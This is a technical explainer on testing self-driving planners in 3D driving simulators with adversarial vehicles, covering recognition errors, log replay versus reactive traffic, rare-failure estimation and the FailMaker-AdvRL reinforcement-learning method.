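# Testing self-driving planners against adversarial vehicles in 3D simulators, and adversaries that take recognition into account

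## Planners, recognition and adversarial vehicles in a driving simulator

A driving simulator is a program that models roads, vehicles and traffic so that developers can run a self-driving system without a real car. They use it to test, among other things, the planner, which is the part of the system that decides where to steer and how fast to go. Some tests add adversarial vehicles, which are simulated vehicles whose behaviour is chosen by training or search to make the self-driving vehicle fail. The self-driving vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle. Any other simulated vehicle, adversarial or not, is called a non-player vehicle, a term from video games.

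The conclusions such a test can support depend on the information the planner receives about surrounding traffic. On a real road, this information comes from recognition (called perception in the technical literature), which detects, classifies and locates road users from sensor data. Many simulator tests skip recognition and give the planner exact positions. Addressing this gap was named as future work for an early method in 2019.

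In this example, the ego vehicle is approaching a junction. A delivery van stopped at the kerb just before the junction hides a car that is about to pull out of the side street and cross.

### From sensor data to steering

Most driving systems divide the work among four modules, which *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines by their outputs. Recognition turns camera images and lidar points (distances measured with laser pulses) into a list of boxes, one for each detected object. At this moment the list includes the van but not the car behind it. Prediction extends each box into a path over the next few seconds, and it predicts that the van will stay still. Planning computes a series of waypoints that lead the ego vehicle past the van and across the junction. Control converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data.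 A moment later, the bonnet of the car appears beyond the van. Unless recognition adds a box for the car, the three later modules cannot take it into account, and the ego vehicle drives on.

Late recognition and weak planning can combine in a single crash. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and found a case in which it hit a stationary vehicle ahead. Apollo's recognition detected that vehicle reliably only within about 20 metres. Full braking, which Apollo caps at 6 m/s², would have stopped the ego vehicle in about 6.5 metres, but the step that smooths the trajectory for passenger comfort kept the braking below that limit. Kim and colleagues blame the planner, which seems right because the ego vehicle had enough room to stop. However, a planner given exact positions from the start would have registered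 the obstacle much sooner, and the test might never have exposed the weak braking.

Many recognition errors are harmless, such as missing a distant car that is not in the ego vehicle's path. In a preliminary study on Pylot, another modular driving system, Wang and colleagues found that 3 per cent of recognition errors led to a failure of the whole system when small errors were included, and 19 per cent when only large ones were counted. A detector's error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to crashes, which is the main reason to test recognition and planning together.

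An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a driving plan or, in some designs, directly into control commands. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, trained one on about 14 hours of human driving. It took the image from a forward-facing camera and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and output steering, throttle and brake. Such a network produces no intermediate list of detected vehicles, so in the van scene a tester has nowhere to insert the hidden car's true position. This also makes it harder to tell, after a crash, whether the network failed to detect the car or detected it and drove badly.

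### What a 3D simulator computes

*AirSim* (Shah, Dey and colleagues, 2017) clearly describes the basic simulation cycle. The vehicle's software receives sensor data and sends back control signals, which a vehicle model converts into forces and torques. A physics engine adds drag, friction and gravity, then computes every body's next position, orientation, and linear and angular velocity and acceleration. The simulator uses these values to generate the next sensor readings. Other traffic needs its own controller. In CARLA's original version, a simple controller made the non-player vehicles keep to their lanes, obey traffic lights and speed limits, and choose a direction at junctions.

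Sensor data are optional, because rendering camera images takes a lot of computation and a planner that works from a list of positions does not need them.

This research often uses three simulators. CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving, built on Unreal Engine, that provides camera images and the exact location and bounding box of every moving object. AirSim, from Microsoft Research, simulates drones and ground vehicles. Microsoft Research's *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform* page now lists it as archived, and development continues in an open-source successor, IAMAI Simulations' *Project AirSim*. MetaDrive omits photorealistic rendering to run faster, and reaches up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary PC, according to Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*.

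CARLA's images have become more realistic since 2017. Version 0.10.0 moved to Unreal Engine 5.5, with better lighting and detail (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*). Version 0.9.16, released later despite its lower number, added scenes rebuilt from real sensor recordings and a model that restyles simulated images from a text prompt (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*).

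### Open loop, closed loop and log replay

In an open-loop test, the driving system produces a plan from recorded data, and the tester scores the plan, often by its distance from what the human driver did. The plan does not affect later inputs. If the system plans to brake for the crossing car, the next recorded image still shows the street from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the plan, moves the ego vehicle and computes new inputs from the new position, so small errors can build up. *CriticalScenes* (2026) points out that a trajectory that looks reasonable beside the recording may turn out differently once the system has to replan repeatedly.

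Open-loop scores have gaps of their own. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined the benchmark NAVSIM, where a simple vehicle model follows a four-second plan while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. The score combines five terms, each between 0 and 1:

score = (no at-fault collision × stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

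The formula does not include the direction of travel. Zhu and colleagues shifted trajectories sideways so that the ego vehicle drove against the direction of traffic for an average of 8.8 metres, and compared 42 of these with matched legal trajectories. The mean scores differed by about 0.00002. Closed-loop testing does not guarantee reliable results either, since some improvements from training reversed when they changed how the simulator turned plans into motion.

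Under log replay, the other vehicles repeat recorded movements and do not react to the ego vehicle. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines log replay with a closed loop. The other vehicles follow real recorded paths while the simulator generates new sensor data for the ego vehicle. Problems arise when the ego vehicle does something the human driver did not. If it slows down for the van, for example, the vehicle behind keeps its recorded speed and runs into it, because the road ahead was clear in the recording.

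Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how often this happens. They rebuilt real drives as 3D scenes and ran four end-to-end driving models in them, once under log replay and once with traffic that brakes for obstacles. Of 656 paired episodes, 195 ended under log replay in a collision that was not the ego vehicle's fault, nearly all of them rear-end collisions. With reactive traffic, the number fell to 9. Collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault rose from 113 to 139, which could be due to chance. The rule for fault was coarse (the ego vehicle was blameless if it was stationary or if a faster vehicle hit it from behind), but it is unlikely to explain a drop from 195 to 9. A raw crash count under log replay is therefore a bad measure of a planner.

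Some testers still choose log replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) argues that log replay is reproducible and isolates the ego vehicle's performance, whereas results with reactive traffic depend partly on the traffic model. Reactive traffic may also be unrealistic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that the usual rule-based model, the Intelligent Driver Model, behaves rigidly and uncooperatively at junctions, and replaces it with vehicles trained on data.

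### Why testers use adversarial vehicles

Dangerous encounters are rare. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) cites a rate of one safety-critical situation in every 30,000 miles of driving. Developers also can't freely stage such encounters on public roads; Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the example of a child running out in front of the car. A simulator can stage them safely, but developers still have to find the dangerous scenarios among a very large number of harmless ones.

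The SafePlanner experiments on Apollo used a fairly simple adversarial search, with a single non-player vehicle, to find hazardous behaviours. The program placed this vehicle in one of eight zones around the ego vehicle and gave it a speed and a manoeuvre, such as cutting in while braking. It ran the simulation and scored the result by three quantities: the distance between the two vehicles, the ego vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and the angle between its heading and the lane. It then kept the best-scoring scenarios, altered them at random and ran them again. After 20,635 runs, Kim and colleagues had 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 distinct causes. These behaviours included crashes and cases where the ego vehicle stopped and never set off again.

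Xu and colleagues began with 3,140 generated scenarios and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of four driving programs crashed. The same four programs then crashed in 60 to 83 per cent of the runs. Because the scenarios were selected for causing crashes, figures like these are very weak evidence of how often the programs would crash in ordinary traffic. Such a search is useful because it finds individual failures, which developers can examine and sometimes repair.

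### What the planner receives

In a true-position test, the planner gets the exact state of other road users from the simulator. In the van scene, it knows the position, heading and speed of the car hidden by the van from the first step, so it can brake for a car that no sensor on the ego vehicle could detect. If it still crashes, and some feasible action would have prevented the crash, the planning is at fault. Stopping in time does not show whether it would stop on a real street.

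In a sensor-based test, the driving system has to work from simulated camera, lidar or radar data, so the van now blocks its view of the car. The camera image first shows only the side of the van, then a strip of the car's bonnet, then the car, and the system has to recognise the car early enough for the planner to react (separate experiments cover the timing of hidden hazards). A test can use images without being sensor-based. One of SafeBench's input types is a picture of the street from above, drawn from the simulator's own data with every vehicle as a box, so recognition plays no part.

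To include recognition in a simulation, testers use simulated sensors, a rule for what is visible, or a statistical model of recognition errors.

Simulated sensors come closest to the real arrangement because the actual recognition software runs on the simulated data, but a failure may come from the simulation itself. In *AETHER*, UniAD, an end-to-end model that also outputs detections, scored 0.380 for detection accuracy on real images and 0.265 on rebuilt images of the same kind of scene, the best result among the seven rendering methods compared. To address this weakness, Li and colleagues marked each simulation step as trustworthy or not, according to how far the ego vehicle had strayed from the recorded path. Only 64 per cent of the at-fault collisions under reactive traffic fell in a trusted step. In *RECAST* (2026), changing only the method of drawing the other vehicle, with the same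 planner and traffic situations, changed the closed-loop results. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, reports that participants said a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing recognition.

A visibility rule takes much less computation. The simulator checks whether straight lines from the ego vehicle's sensors reach the other car or hit the van first. While the van blocks them, the simulator leaves the car off the planner's list. Once enough of the car is visible, the simulator gives the planner its exact state. This rule covers occlusion, where another road user or a fixed object blocks a road user from view, but it doesn't cover cases where recognition misses a road user in plain view.

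A statistical model covers those cases without drawing a single image. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write the world as recognition reports it as W̃ = W + E, where W is the true list of road users and E is the error. The driving software then responds to W + E in place of W. The errors can be of several kinds:

- a missed road user, or one that is not there
- a wrong class, such as a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian
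- a wrong position, size or speed
- an error that develops over time, as when the system loses track of a car it had already detected

Piazzoni and colleagues estimated the errors by running Apollo's recognition on a public set of real recordings, then compared camera, lidar and combined set-ups in simulation. The timing of errors matters a good deal. A detector that misses the crossing car for a whole second is more likely to cause a crash than one that misses it in every third frame, even if both have the same average error.

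*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) adds errors in position, speed and lane offset to the simulator's true values. The errors are chosen rather than measured. Every scenario runs twice, once with the errors and once without, which isolates their effect on the driving. This does not show whether a real camera or lidar would ever produce those errors.

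### Adversaries that take recognition into account

A test can include recognition even if the adversary does not take it into account. For example, recognition was running when Apollo detected the stationary vehicle late, and the late detection contributed to the crash. But the search scored only distances and angles, so it found the detection problem by chance.

A perception-aware adversary takes into account what the ego vehicle can or will recognise when searching for a collision. In the van scene, an ordinary adversary varies the crossing car's speed and starting point until a collision occurs. A perception-aware one might also move the van so that the car comes into view as late as possible, or choose an angle from which the detector tends to miss the car. It can use any of the three ways of including recognition. A visibility rule is enough to hide the car, but exploiting a particular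 detector's mistakes requires that detector or a good model of its errors.

*MoDitector* runs Pylot in CARLA with simulated sensors and varies the weather and the paths of the non-player vehicles. The tester names a target module, and the search favours scenarios in which that module makes large errors and the others make small ones. With recognition as the target, it found an average of 55.3 qualifying failures, compared with 18.3 for the best of three other methods. In an earlier trial by Wang and colleagues, two existing search methods that did not take the modules into account produced 98 and 265 failures, of which only 9 and 6, respectively, were due to recognition alone.

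These counts include a failure only if the target module errs and no other module errs at any point in the scenario. This strict definition makes the cause clear but excludes mixed cases, which were common. Of the 265 failures, 190 did not meet the definition for any module. A crash like Apollo's, with late detection followed by weak braking, would not count.

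## What an adversarial search can show, with and without recognition

### The test as a game

An adversarial test can be written as a game between the ego vehicle and the vehicles around it. Let s be the state of the simulation at one moment: the position, heading and speed of every vehicle. The planner is a rule π that turns its input into an action a, such as braking at 3 m/s². In a true-position test, the input is the state itself:

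a = π(s)

When a test includes recognition, a function h stands between the world and the planner:

a = π(h(s))

In the van scene, s includes the car in the side street from the first step, while h(s) omits it until it comes into view and the detector detects it. Detection errors vary from frame to frame, so h is usually random. Real systems also remember earlier frames, which this notation does not represent.

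Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, set out the test in nearly this form. Each vehicle has an observation function that determines what it receives of the state, so the mathematics has a place for h, although Wachi studied decision-making and left image recognition aside. The planner under test follows fixed rules while the adversarial vehicles learn. Since only one side adapts, the game reduces to a search problem:

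choose x from X to make J(x) as large as possible

Here x is everything the adversary controls in the scenario, such as starting positions, speeds and steering. X is the set of behaviours the tester allows, and J is a failure score, which might rise as the gap between the vehicles shrinks. The same x can score differently under π(s) and π(h(s)).

The limits on X matter because an unrestricted vehicle can often force a crash. *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety* (Capito, Weng and colleagues, 2020) works out when this happens by letting both vehicles choose their moves. The adversary tries to come within a set distance of the ego vehicle as soon as possible, and the ego vehicle tries to delay this. If they start close enough together, the adversary has a strategy that succeeds against every response within the assumed limits on speed and acceleration.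 From further away it has no such guarantee, so the method predicts that the ego vehicle will hold its current acceleration and steering, and uses that prediction to plan the adversary's approach. We learn nothing about the planner under test from a crash that an adversary could force on any planner. Capito and colleagues therefore confine the adversary to admissible states and actions, which can encode traffic rules.

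Another safeguard is to check each crash afterwards. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rewind the simulation to one reaction time before the crash. They then rerun it with different planner settings, or with a separate collision-avoiding program controlling the ego vehicle. If the rerun ends without a crash, they class the failure as avoidable.

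### Three aims of a search

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three tasks that are easy to confuse. If p(x) is the probability of behaviour x in real traffic, they are:

- falsification, which looks for any x that makes the system fail
- most-likely failure analysis, which looks for the failing x with the highest p(x)
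- failure probability estimation, which computes P_fail, the combined probability of every failing x

Falsification needs no model of how people drive. The search that exposed 520 hazardous behaviours in Apollo was a falsification search. However, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

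A search for the most likely failure has to reward ordinary behaviour. Adaptive stress testing does this by adding the logarithm of each action's probability to the search's reward at every time step. In the van scene, a car that pulls out at normal speed would then score higher than one that pulls out at 100 km/h, if both cause a crash. The most likely failure can still be a misleading measure of risk, because a thousand other failures, each slightly less likely, may together be far more common.

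*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure rate accomplishes all three tasks, since building the estimate involves finding failures, which the tester can then rank by likelihood. This is right in principle, but errors in p(x) carry over into the estimate, and p(x) comes from expert judgement or recorded traffic and is least certain for rare behaviour. A single avoidable crash found by falsification is evidence of a planner fault even if p(x) is badly wrong.

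### Estimating a rare failure rate

The direct way to estimate P_fail is to draw N behaviours from p, simulate each one and count the failures. For a rare failure with true probability μ, the relative error of this estimate is about √(1/(Nμ)). If μ is one in a million, a relative error of 10 per cent requires

N = 1 / (0.1² × 0.000001) = 100 million runs

and would produce only about 100 failures.

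Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing behaviours from a test distribution q, in which failures are more common, and then correcting for the exaggeration:

estimated P_fail = (1/N) × sum over failed runs of p(x)/q(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the run's weight. Suppose q produces the one-in-a-million failure in 1 per cent of runs and every failed run has the same weight, 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001. About 10,000 runs then give the same 10 per cent error. Around 100 of them fail, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million.

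The weights would be constant only under the best possible q, which would produce nothing but failures, in proportion to their natural probability. Constructing that q requires P_fail, which is unknown. In traffic with many vehicles the weights can vary enormously, because each is a product with one factor per time step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, limit this variation by altering one vehicle at a time. At each critical moment they select the vehicle whose possible actions are most dangerous, based on how common each action is and how likely it is to cause a crash. They make that vehicle's dangerous actions more frequent and let the others drive naturally, so the others' factors equal 1.

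*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, over about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban route. It estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The study bypassed recognition and gave Autoware true positions, so the estimate describes its decisions under perfect recognition.

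Importance sampling also works when the simulation includes recognition. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) simulated a car that follows another at 70 km/h and must brake when the one in front stops. They replaced the camera detector with a statistical model of its errors on real images, based on the other vehicle's type, position and orientation and how much of it was hidden. The only random element was whether the detector found the car in each frame, so the search varied recognition errors but not the other vehicle's behaviour. They counted a gap of less than 2 metres as a crash.

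| Test distribution | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's modelled error rates | 0 in 10,000 runs | 0 |
| A miss in half of all frames, at any distance | 77 in 100 runs | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Learned: more misses only where they matter | 52 in 100 runs | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

If the learned estimate is right, the estimate based on the most crashes is too low by a factor of about 10³³. Missing half of all frames, including those at harmless distances, produces crashes in ways so improbable that their weights are almost zero. With 1,000 runs, the estimate based on the most crashes rose to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which supports the higher, learned estimate. It also had a smaller relative standard error, about 18 per cent against 76 per cent for the learned estimate, so a tester who looked only at precision would have picked the wrong one.

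Arief, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) that a test can greatly underestimate the failure probability, with a small measured error, whenever the test distribution neglects a region of failures. Their example is a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that causes a failure if it is very high or very low. If the limits are 4 and −3, the true failure probability is about 0.00138. A tester who knows only of the upper limit and centres the test distribution on 4 will almost never draw a value below −3. The estimate will settle near 0.00003, over 40 times too low, and its measured error will be small. The equivalent in a driving test would be sampling dangerous cut-ins heavily and hardly ever sampling a car emerging from behind a van.

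In their estimates, Innes and Ramamoorthy also assume that misses in successive frames are independent once distance and the other listed factors are fixed. On that assumption, a detector with 99 per cent accuracy running at 20 frames a second misses a car for a full second with probability 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But low sun that hides a car in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so the real probability could be many orders of magnitude higher.

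### When a search finds no failure

If a system fails once in a million runs, the chance of seeing no failure in a million randomly drawn runs is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. Bringing that chance down to 5 per cent would take about three million runs. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses a general version of this result to argue that mileage cannot establish safety. For a target of one fatality in a billion hours, the paper estimates that some 30 billion miles of driving would be needed, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

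This arithmetic applies to random samples from p. An adversarial search chooses each run based on earlier ones, so a search that finds no crash does not show how probable a crash is. The search may have settled on a near miss that no small change could turn into a crash, for example, or the tester may have excluded the dangerous behaviour from X. Corso and colleagues suggest measuring coverage, such as the size of the largest region of X that contains no tested behaviour, but this is hard to compute when x has many dimensions.

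Small gaps in coverage can hide real faults. In one of the Autoware runs, another vehicle edged into a roundabout, and Autoware replanned its path and then stayed stuck. Liu and colleagues found that this happened only when the two vehicles were in a specific relative position. The developers have since fixed the fault.

The simulator can also hide failures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may match reality for one planner but not for its successor. For example, a new planner might occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers but may not confuse the simulated ones.

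### A braking example

The effect of recognition on a crash comes down largely to distance. Take an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. Half a second passes between detection and the start of braking, and the brakes then slow the car at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

If recognition detects the vehicle at 30 metres, the ego vehicle stops with 3.75 metres to spare. If recognition detects it at 15 metres, the delay uses up 7.5 metres and leaves 7.5 for braking. The speed at impact is then

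√(15² − 2 × 6 × 7.5) = √135 ≈ 11.6 m/s

or about 42 km/h. The planner responds in the same way in both cases, with the same delay and full braking. At the 20 metres within which Apollo reliably detected a stationary vehicle, the impact speed would be 8.7 m/s. The ego vehicle in that Apollo test had room to stop only because it was moving more slowly.

The same equation shows that 15 metres is enough to stop from about 10.7 m/s (39 km/h). A planner that slows to this speed whenever its view ahead shrinks to 15 metres can stop for a stationary vehicle it has not yet detected. Crossing traffic is harder, because the other car also moves during the delay.

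### What true-position tests miss

In a true-position test of this example, the planner receives the stationary vehicle's position from the start, perhaps at 60 metres, and stops easily. More runs will not expose the crash at 11.6 m/s, because none of them includes late detection. If the tester lets the adversary move the parked van along the kerb, the failure score stays the same unless the van obstructs the road, so the search does not favour the position that conceals the crossing car longest.

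Recognition also removes distinctions on which the planner could otherwise act. Compare a state with a car behind the van and one with an empty side street. Until the car comes into view, h gives the same output for both, so a planner without other clues must take the same action in both. It can protect itself only by slowing down for a car that may not exist. A planner given true positions never faces this choice, so a true-position test cannot establish whether it is cautious enough around blocked views. (Game theorists call a game in which the players have different pictures of the situation a hypergame, an idea that some researchers have applied to hidden road users.)

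In a closed loop, late detection delays braking, which brings the ego vehicle closer to the van and changes the angle of the next image. An error rate measured on recorded images may therefore not hold on the path the ego vehicle actually takes. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* adds errors to true positions, which lets such effects develop with little computation. Its experiments use HighwayEnv, a simple simulator with no recognition software of its own, and it describes the method as a proxy that does not replace high-fidelity testing.

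Conversely, a crash found with true positions can disappear when recognition is included. Suppose the crossing point is 60 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, which again travels at 15 m/s, and the hidden car will block the lane from 5.0 to 6.5 seconds after the start. The planner's fault is that, for comfort, it never brakes harder than 2 m/s².

With true positions, the ego vehicle begins to brake after half a second. It cannot stop within the remaining 52.5 metres and hits the car at the crossing point after about 6.1 seconds, at 3.9 m/s. With recognition, the van hides the car until the ego vehicle is 15 metres from the crossing point. The ego vehicle therefore keeps its speed for longer and reaches the crossing point after 4.0 seconds. Assuming it must travel 7 metres to clear the other car's path, it is clear by about 4.5 seconds, before the car arrives, so the late detection happens to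 prevent a crash.

The weak braking is still a fault that developers should repair, and a slightly later start by the ego vehicle could bring the crash back. The true-position test exposed this fault, but the crash it produced did not happen once recognition was included. Because recognition can remove crashes as well as add them, a crash rate measured with true positions is not strictly a minimum, although it will probably be too low in most traffic.

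The check for avoidable failures can also mislabel a crash as unavoidable if the tester doesn't rewind far enough. In the crash at 11.6 m/s, the ego vehicle brakes for only 0.56 seconds before impact. If the tester rewinds by half a second, the vehicle is already braking at the limit, so braking differently can't prevent the collision. If swerving is also impossible, the check labels the failure unavoidable and may discard it, even though earlier detection or a slower approach would have prevented it.

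### Whether to test the planner separately

True-position testing remains common for practical reasons. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners and researchers, found that 75 per cent of participants test modules separately. Innes and Ramamoorthy say that drawing and processing images makes a simulation about ten times as expensive.

Repeatability matters at least as much. Nishiyama and colleagues assume that the same planner and scenario always produce the same result, so they can rewind a crash and attribute any difference in the result to the planner. With random recognition errors, a rerun might avoid the crash only because the detector happened to work the second time. Fixing the random numbers helps only partly, because a different action leads to different images. Without recognition, it is also easier to attribute an avoidable crash to the planner.

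Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that developers can test sensing offline on large sets of labelled recordings, because the ego vehicle's actions have little effect on whether a detector is right, and altered recordings can compensate where they do. Planning has to be tested interactively, they say, because other drivers respond to the ego vehicle's actions. They also propose redundant sensing, in which at least two independent subsystems can detect any object, and calculate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would then be enough to validate the sensing system. That figure depends on the subsystems failing independently, but a van that blocks the camera's view of a car usually blocks the lidar's as well.

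The main objection is that parts that pass separate tests may be unsafe together. In the braking example, the planner stops for every obstacle reported to it at 26.25 metres or more, and a detector might find 99 per cent of vehicles in a set of recordings. Both could pass their tests, but the ego vehicle would still crash if the detector missed the stationary vehicle until it was 15 metres away. In later experiments, driving systems with high recognition scores still planned badly, which suggests that the problem also occurs in practice.

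Separate tests of recognition and planning can support a conclusion about the whole system if they share a condition. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, the recognition test would have to show that the obstacle is detected by 26.25 metres, and the planner test would have to show that the car stops safely from that distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly tie the accuracy required of sensing to the planner's estimate of how good each action is, and they reject position error on a fixed map as a sufficient measure. Such conditions are hard to state for every speed, layout and kind of error, and it is hard to check that they hold in the situations the planner itself creates. No detector can meet the 26.25-metre condition when a van blocks the view beyond 15 metres, so the planner has to slow down, and its test must include the blocked view.

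Liu and colleagues found the Autoware roundabout fault with recognition bypassed, and they say that modular testing would have had difficulty finding it. The fault is therefore a reason to test planners in continuous, varied traffic, but it does not show whether that traffic should reach the planner through recognition.

How much the combination matters depends on how often recognition is late. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a probabilistic model in which recognition can detect a hazard on time or late, and the planner can fail in either case. In this model, most of the accident risk came from planner failures after timely detection, and making the planner 100 times as likely to fail after late detection hardly changed that risk.

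A rough calculation shows why. If recognition is late for one hazard in 10,000, and the planner is then 100 times as likely to fail, late detections add about 1 per cent to the risk. If recognition is late for one hazard in 100, the risk about doubles. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that their assumed recognition failure rates, such as one in 10,000, are probably very optimistic. Their result supports testing the planner on its own for a vehicle whose recognition is already that good. It gives little support where blocked views or detector errors make late recognition common, which are the conditions a perception-aware adversary searches for.

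## Experiments with vehicles trained to make a rule-based planner crash

FailMaker-AdvRL is the 2019 method that left perception to future work. Wachi, of IBM Research, presented it that August at IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. The method trains adversarial vehicles by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards.

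In conference slides, Wachi compared the idea to an exercise in astronaut training, in which one astronaut tests a colleague by following an instruction on a "green card", such as to pretend to be sick. The slides' reasons for using learning are that testers don't have to specify the adversaries' behaviour in detail, and that trained adversaries may make the planner fail in ways people would not think of.

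### Four problems and their remedies

Wachi identified four problems with the obvious approach of rewarding the adversaries whenever the ego vehicle fails, and designed a remedy for each.

An adversary with no other goal soon learns to ram the ego vehicle, which almost no planner could prevent. Wachi therefore gives each adversary a personal reward for driving well, and adds the reward for the ego vehicle's failure to it:

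r = personal reward + α × adversarial reward

The number α is the weight given to the adversarial reward, which an adversary earns when the planner fails. Suppose that ramming lowers an adversary's personal reward by 5 points over an episode (one simulated drive). The adversarial reward for the vehicle most to blame adds up to 1 over the episode, so ramming increases that vehicle's total reward only if α is greater than about 5. An adversary that provokes a crash without damaging itself loses no personal reward, so it gains at any positive α. Wachi does not state which α the experiments used.

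When several adversaries are on the road, it may be unclear which of them caused a failure, and rewarding all of them would reinforce behaviour unrelated to it. After a failure, FailMaker-AdvRL reruns the simulation with the planner and one adversary at a time. If the ego vehicle still fails, that adversary is a class 1 contributor. The method then tests the remaining adversaries in pairs to find class 2 contributors, and continues up to a group size that the tester chooses. The number of reruns grows quickly with group size, and ten adversaries can require 10 single runs, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Wachi suggests keeping the groups small, since most traffic accidents involve only a few cars. The procedure never runs the planner without adversaries, so if the planner would have crashed on an empty road, every adversary would count as a contributor.

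The adversaries learn only at the end of an episode whether the ego vehicle failed. By then they have taken many actions, with no indication of which ones mattered. Wachi spreads the reward over the time steps according to how close the adversary was to the ego vehicle:

g = exp(−β × distance)

Each time step's share is its g divided by the sum of g over all steps. A larger β concentrates the reward on the closest moments. With β = 2 and an adversary that approaches over three time steps, the shares are:

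| Distance | g | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.135 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.670 | 0.57 |

The right β depends on the unit of distance. Wachi used β = 2 in a small test world where the vehicles' goals lay less than one unit from the centre. At distances of 10, 5 and 2 metres, the same β would give the last step over 99 per cent of the reward, so the adversary would learn almost nothing about its approach. Other contributors to the failure also receive a reward based on their own closeness, with a lower weight for those that needed a partner to cause it.

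A good planner also rarely fails, so the adversaries have few failures to learn from. They learn from stored experience, and if failures make up 3.4 per cent of it, a random batch of 1,024 samples contains about 35 from failed episodes. FailMaker-AdvRL keeps successes and failures in separate stores and draws a set share of each batch from each store. In the small test world, failures made up half of each batch for the first 2,500 episodes and three quarters (768 of 1,024 samples) afterwards.

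The adversaries are trained with MADDPG, an existing algorithm for training several agents together. Each adversary has one neural network that chooses its actions and another, the critic, that estimates how much reward will follow. During training, the critic receives the observations and actions of every vehicle, including the ego vehicle. Wachi considers this acceptable because the method is for developers, who have access to their own planner.

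### The test in AirSim

Wachi first tried the method on simple agents moving in a two-dimensional plane. The agent under test headed for its goal by the shortest path and backed away from any other agent that came close. It failed in 2.4 per cent of episodes with one ordinary agent present and in 95.6 per cent with one trained adversary. The adversary failed in 1.0 per cent.

The driving test used AirSim's coastal environment, with all vehicles on a two-lane, one-way road. A person had driven the route beforehand to provide a single reference path for all vehicles. The planner steered the ego vehicle back towards this path whenever it strayed. If another vehicle came closer than a set threshold, the planner acted to keep its distance from the nearest one. The adversaries' personal reward depended on staying near the path and driving fast. Every vehicle received the true state of the simulation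 at every time step.

Wachi ran 1,000 test episodes for each version of the method. The table gives the percentage in which each vehicle failed.

| Training of the adversaries | Ego vehicle, one adversary | Adversary | Ego vehicle, two adversaries | Adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only (ordinary vehicles) | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.0 and 2.0 |
| Adversarial reward only (pure attackers) | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 and 98.2 |
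| Both rewards | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 2.5 and 2.9 |
| Both, with separate stores | 8.1 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 3.6 and 3.1 |
| Both, spread by closeness | 42.3 | 1.8 | 56.7 | 1.7 and 2.1 |
| Both, spread by closeness, with reruns | 65.6 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 3.1 and 3.3 |
| Full method | 78.1 | 2.8 | 84.5 | 3.2 and 3.4 |

With the full method and one adversary, the ego vehicle failed in 78.1 per cent of episodes and the adversary in 2.8 per cent, about as rarely as an ordinary vehicle. The ego vehicle therefore failed alone in at least 75.3 per cent of episodes. With two adversaries, it failed alone in at least 77.9 per cent. The pure attacker almost always failed along with the ego vehicle.

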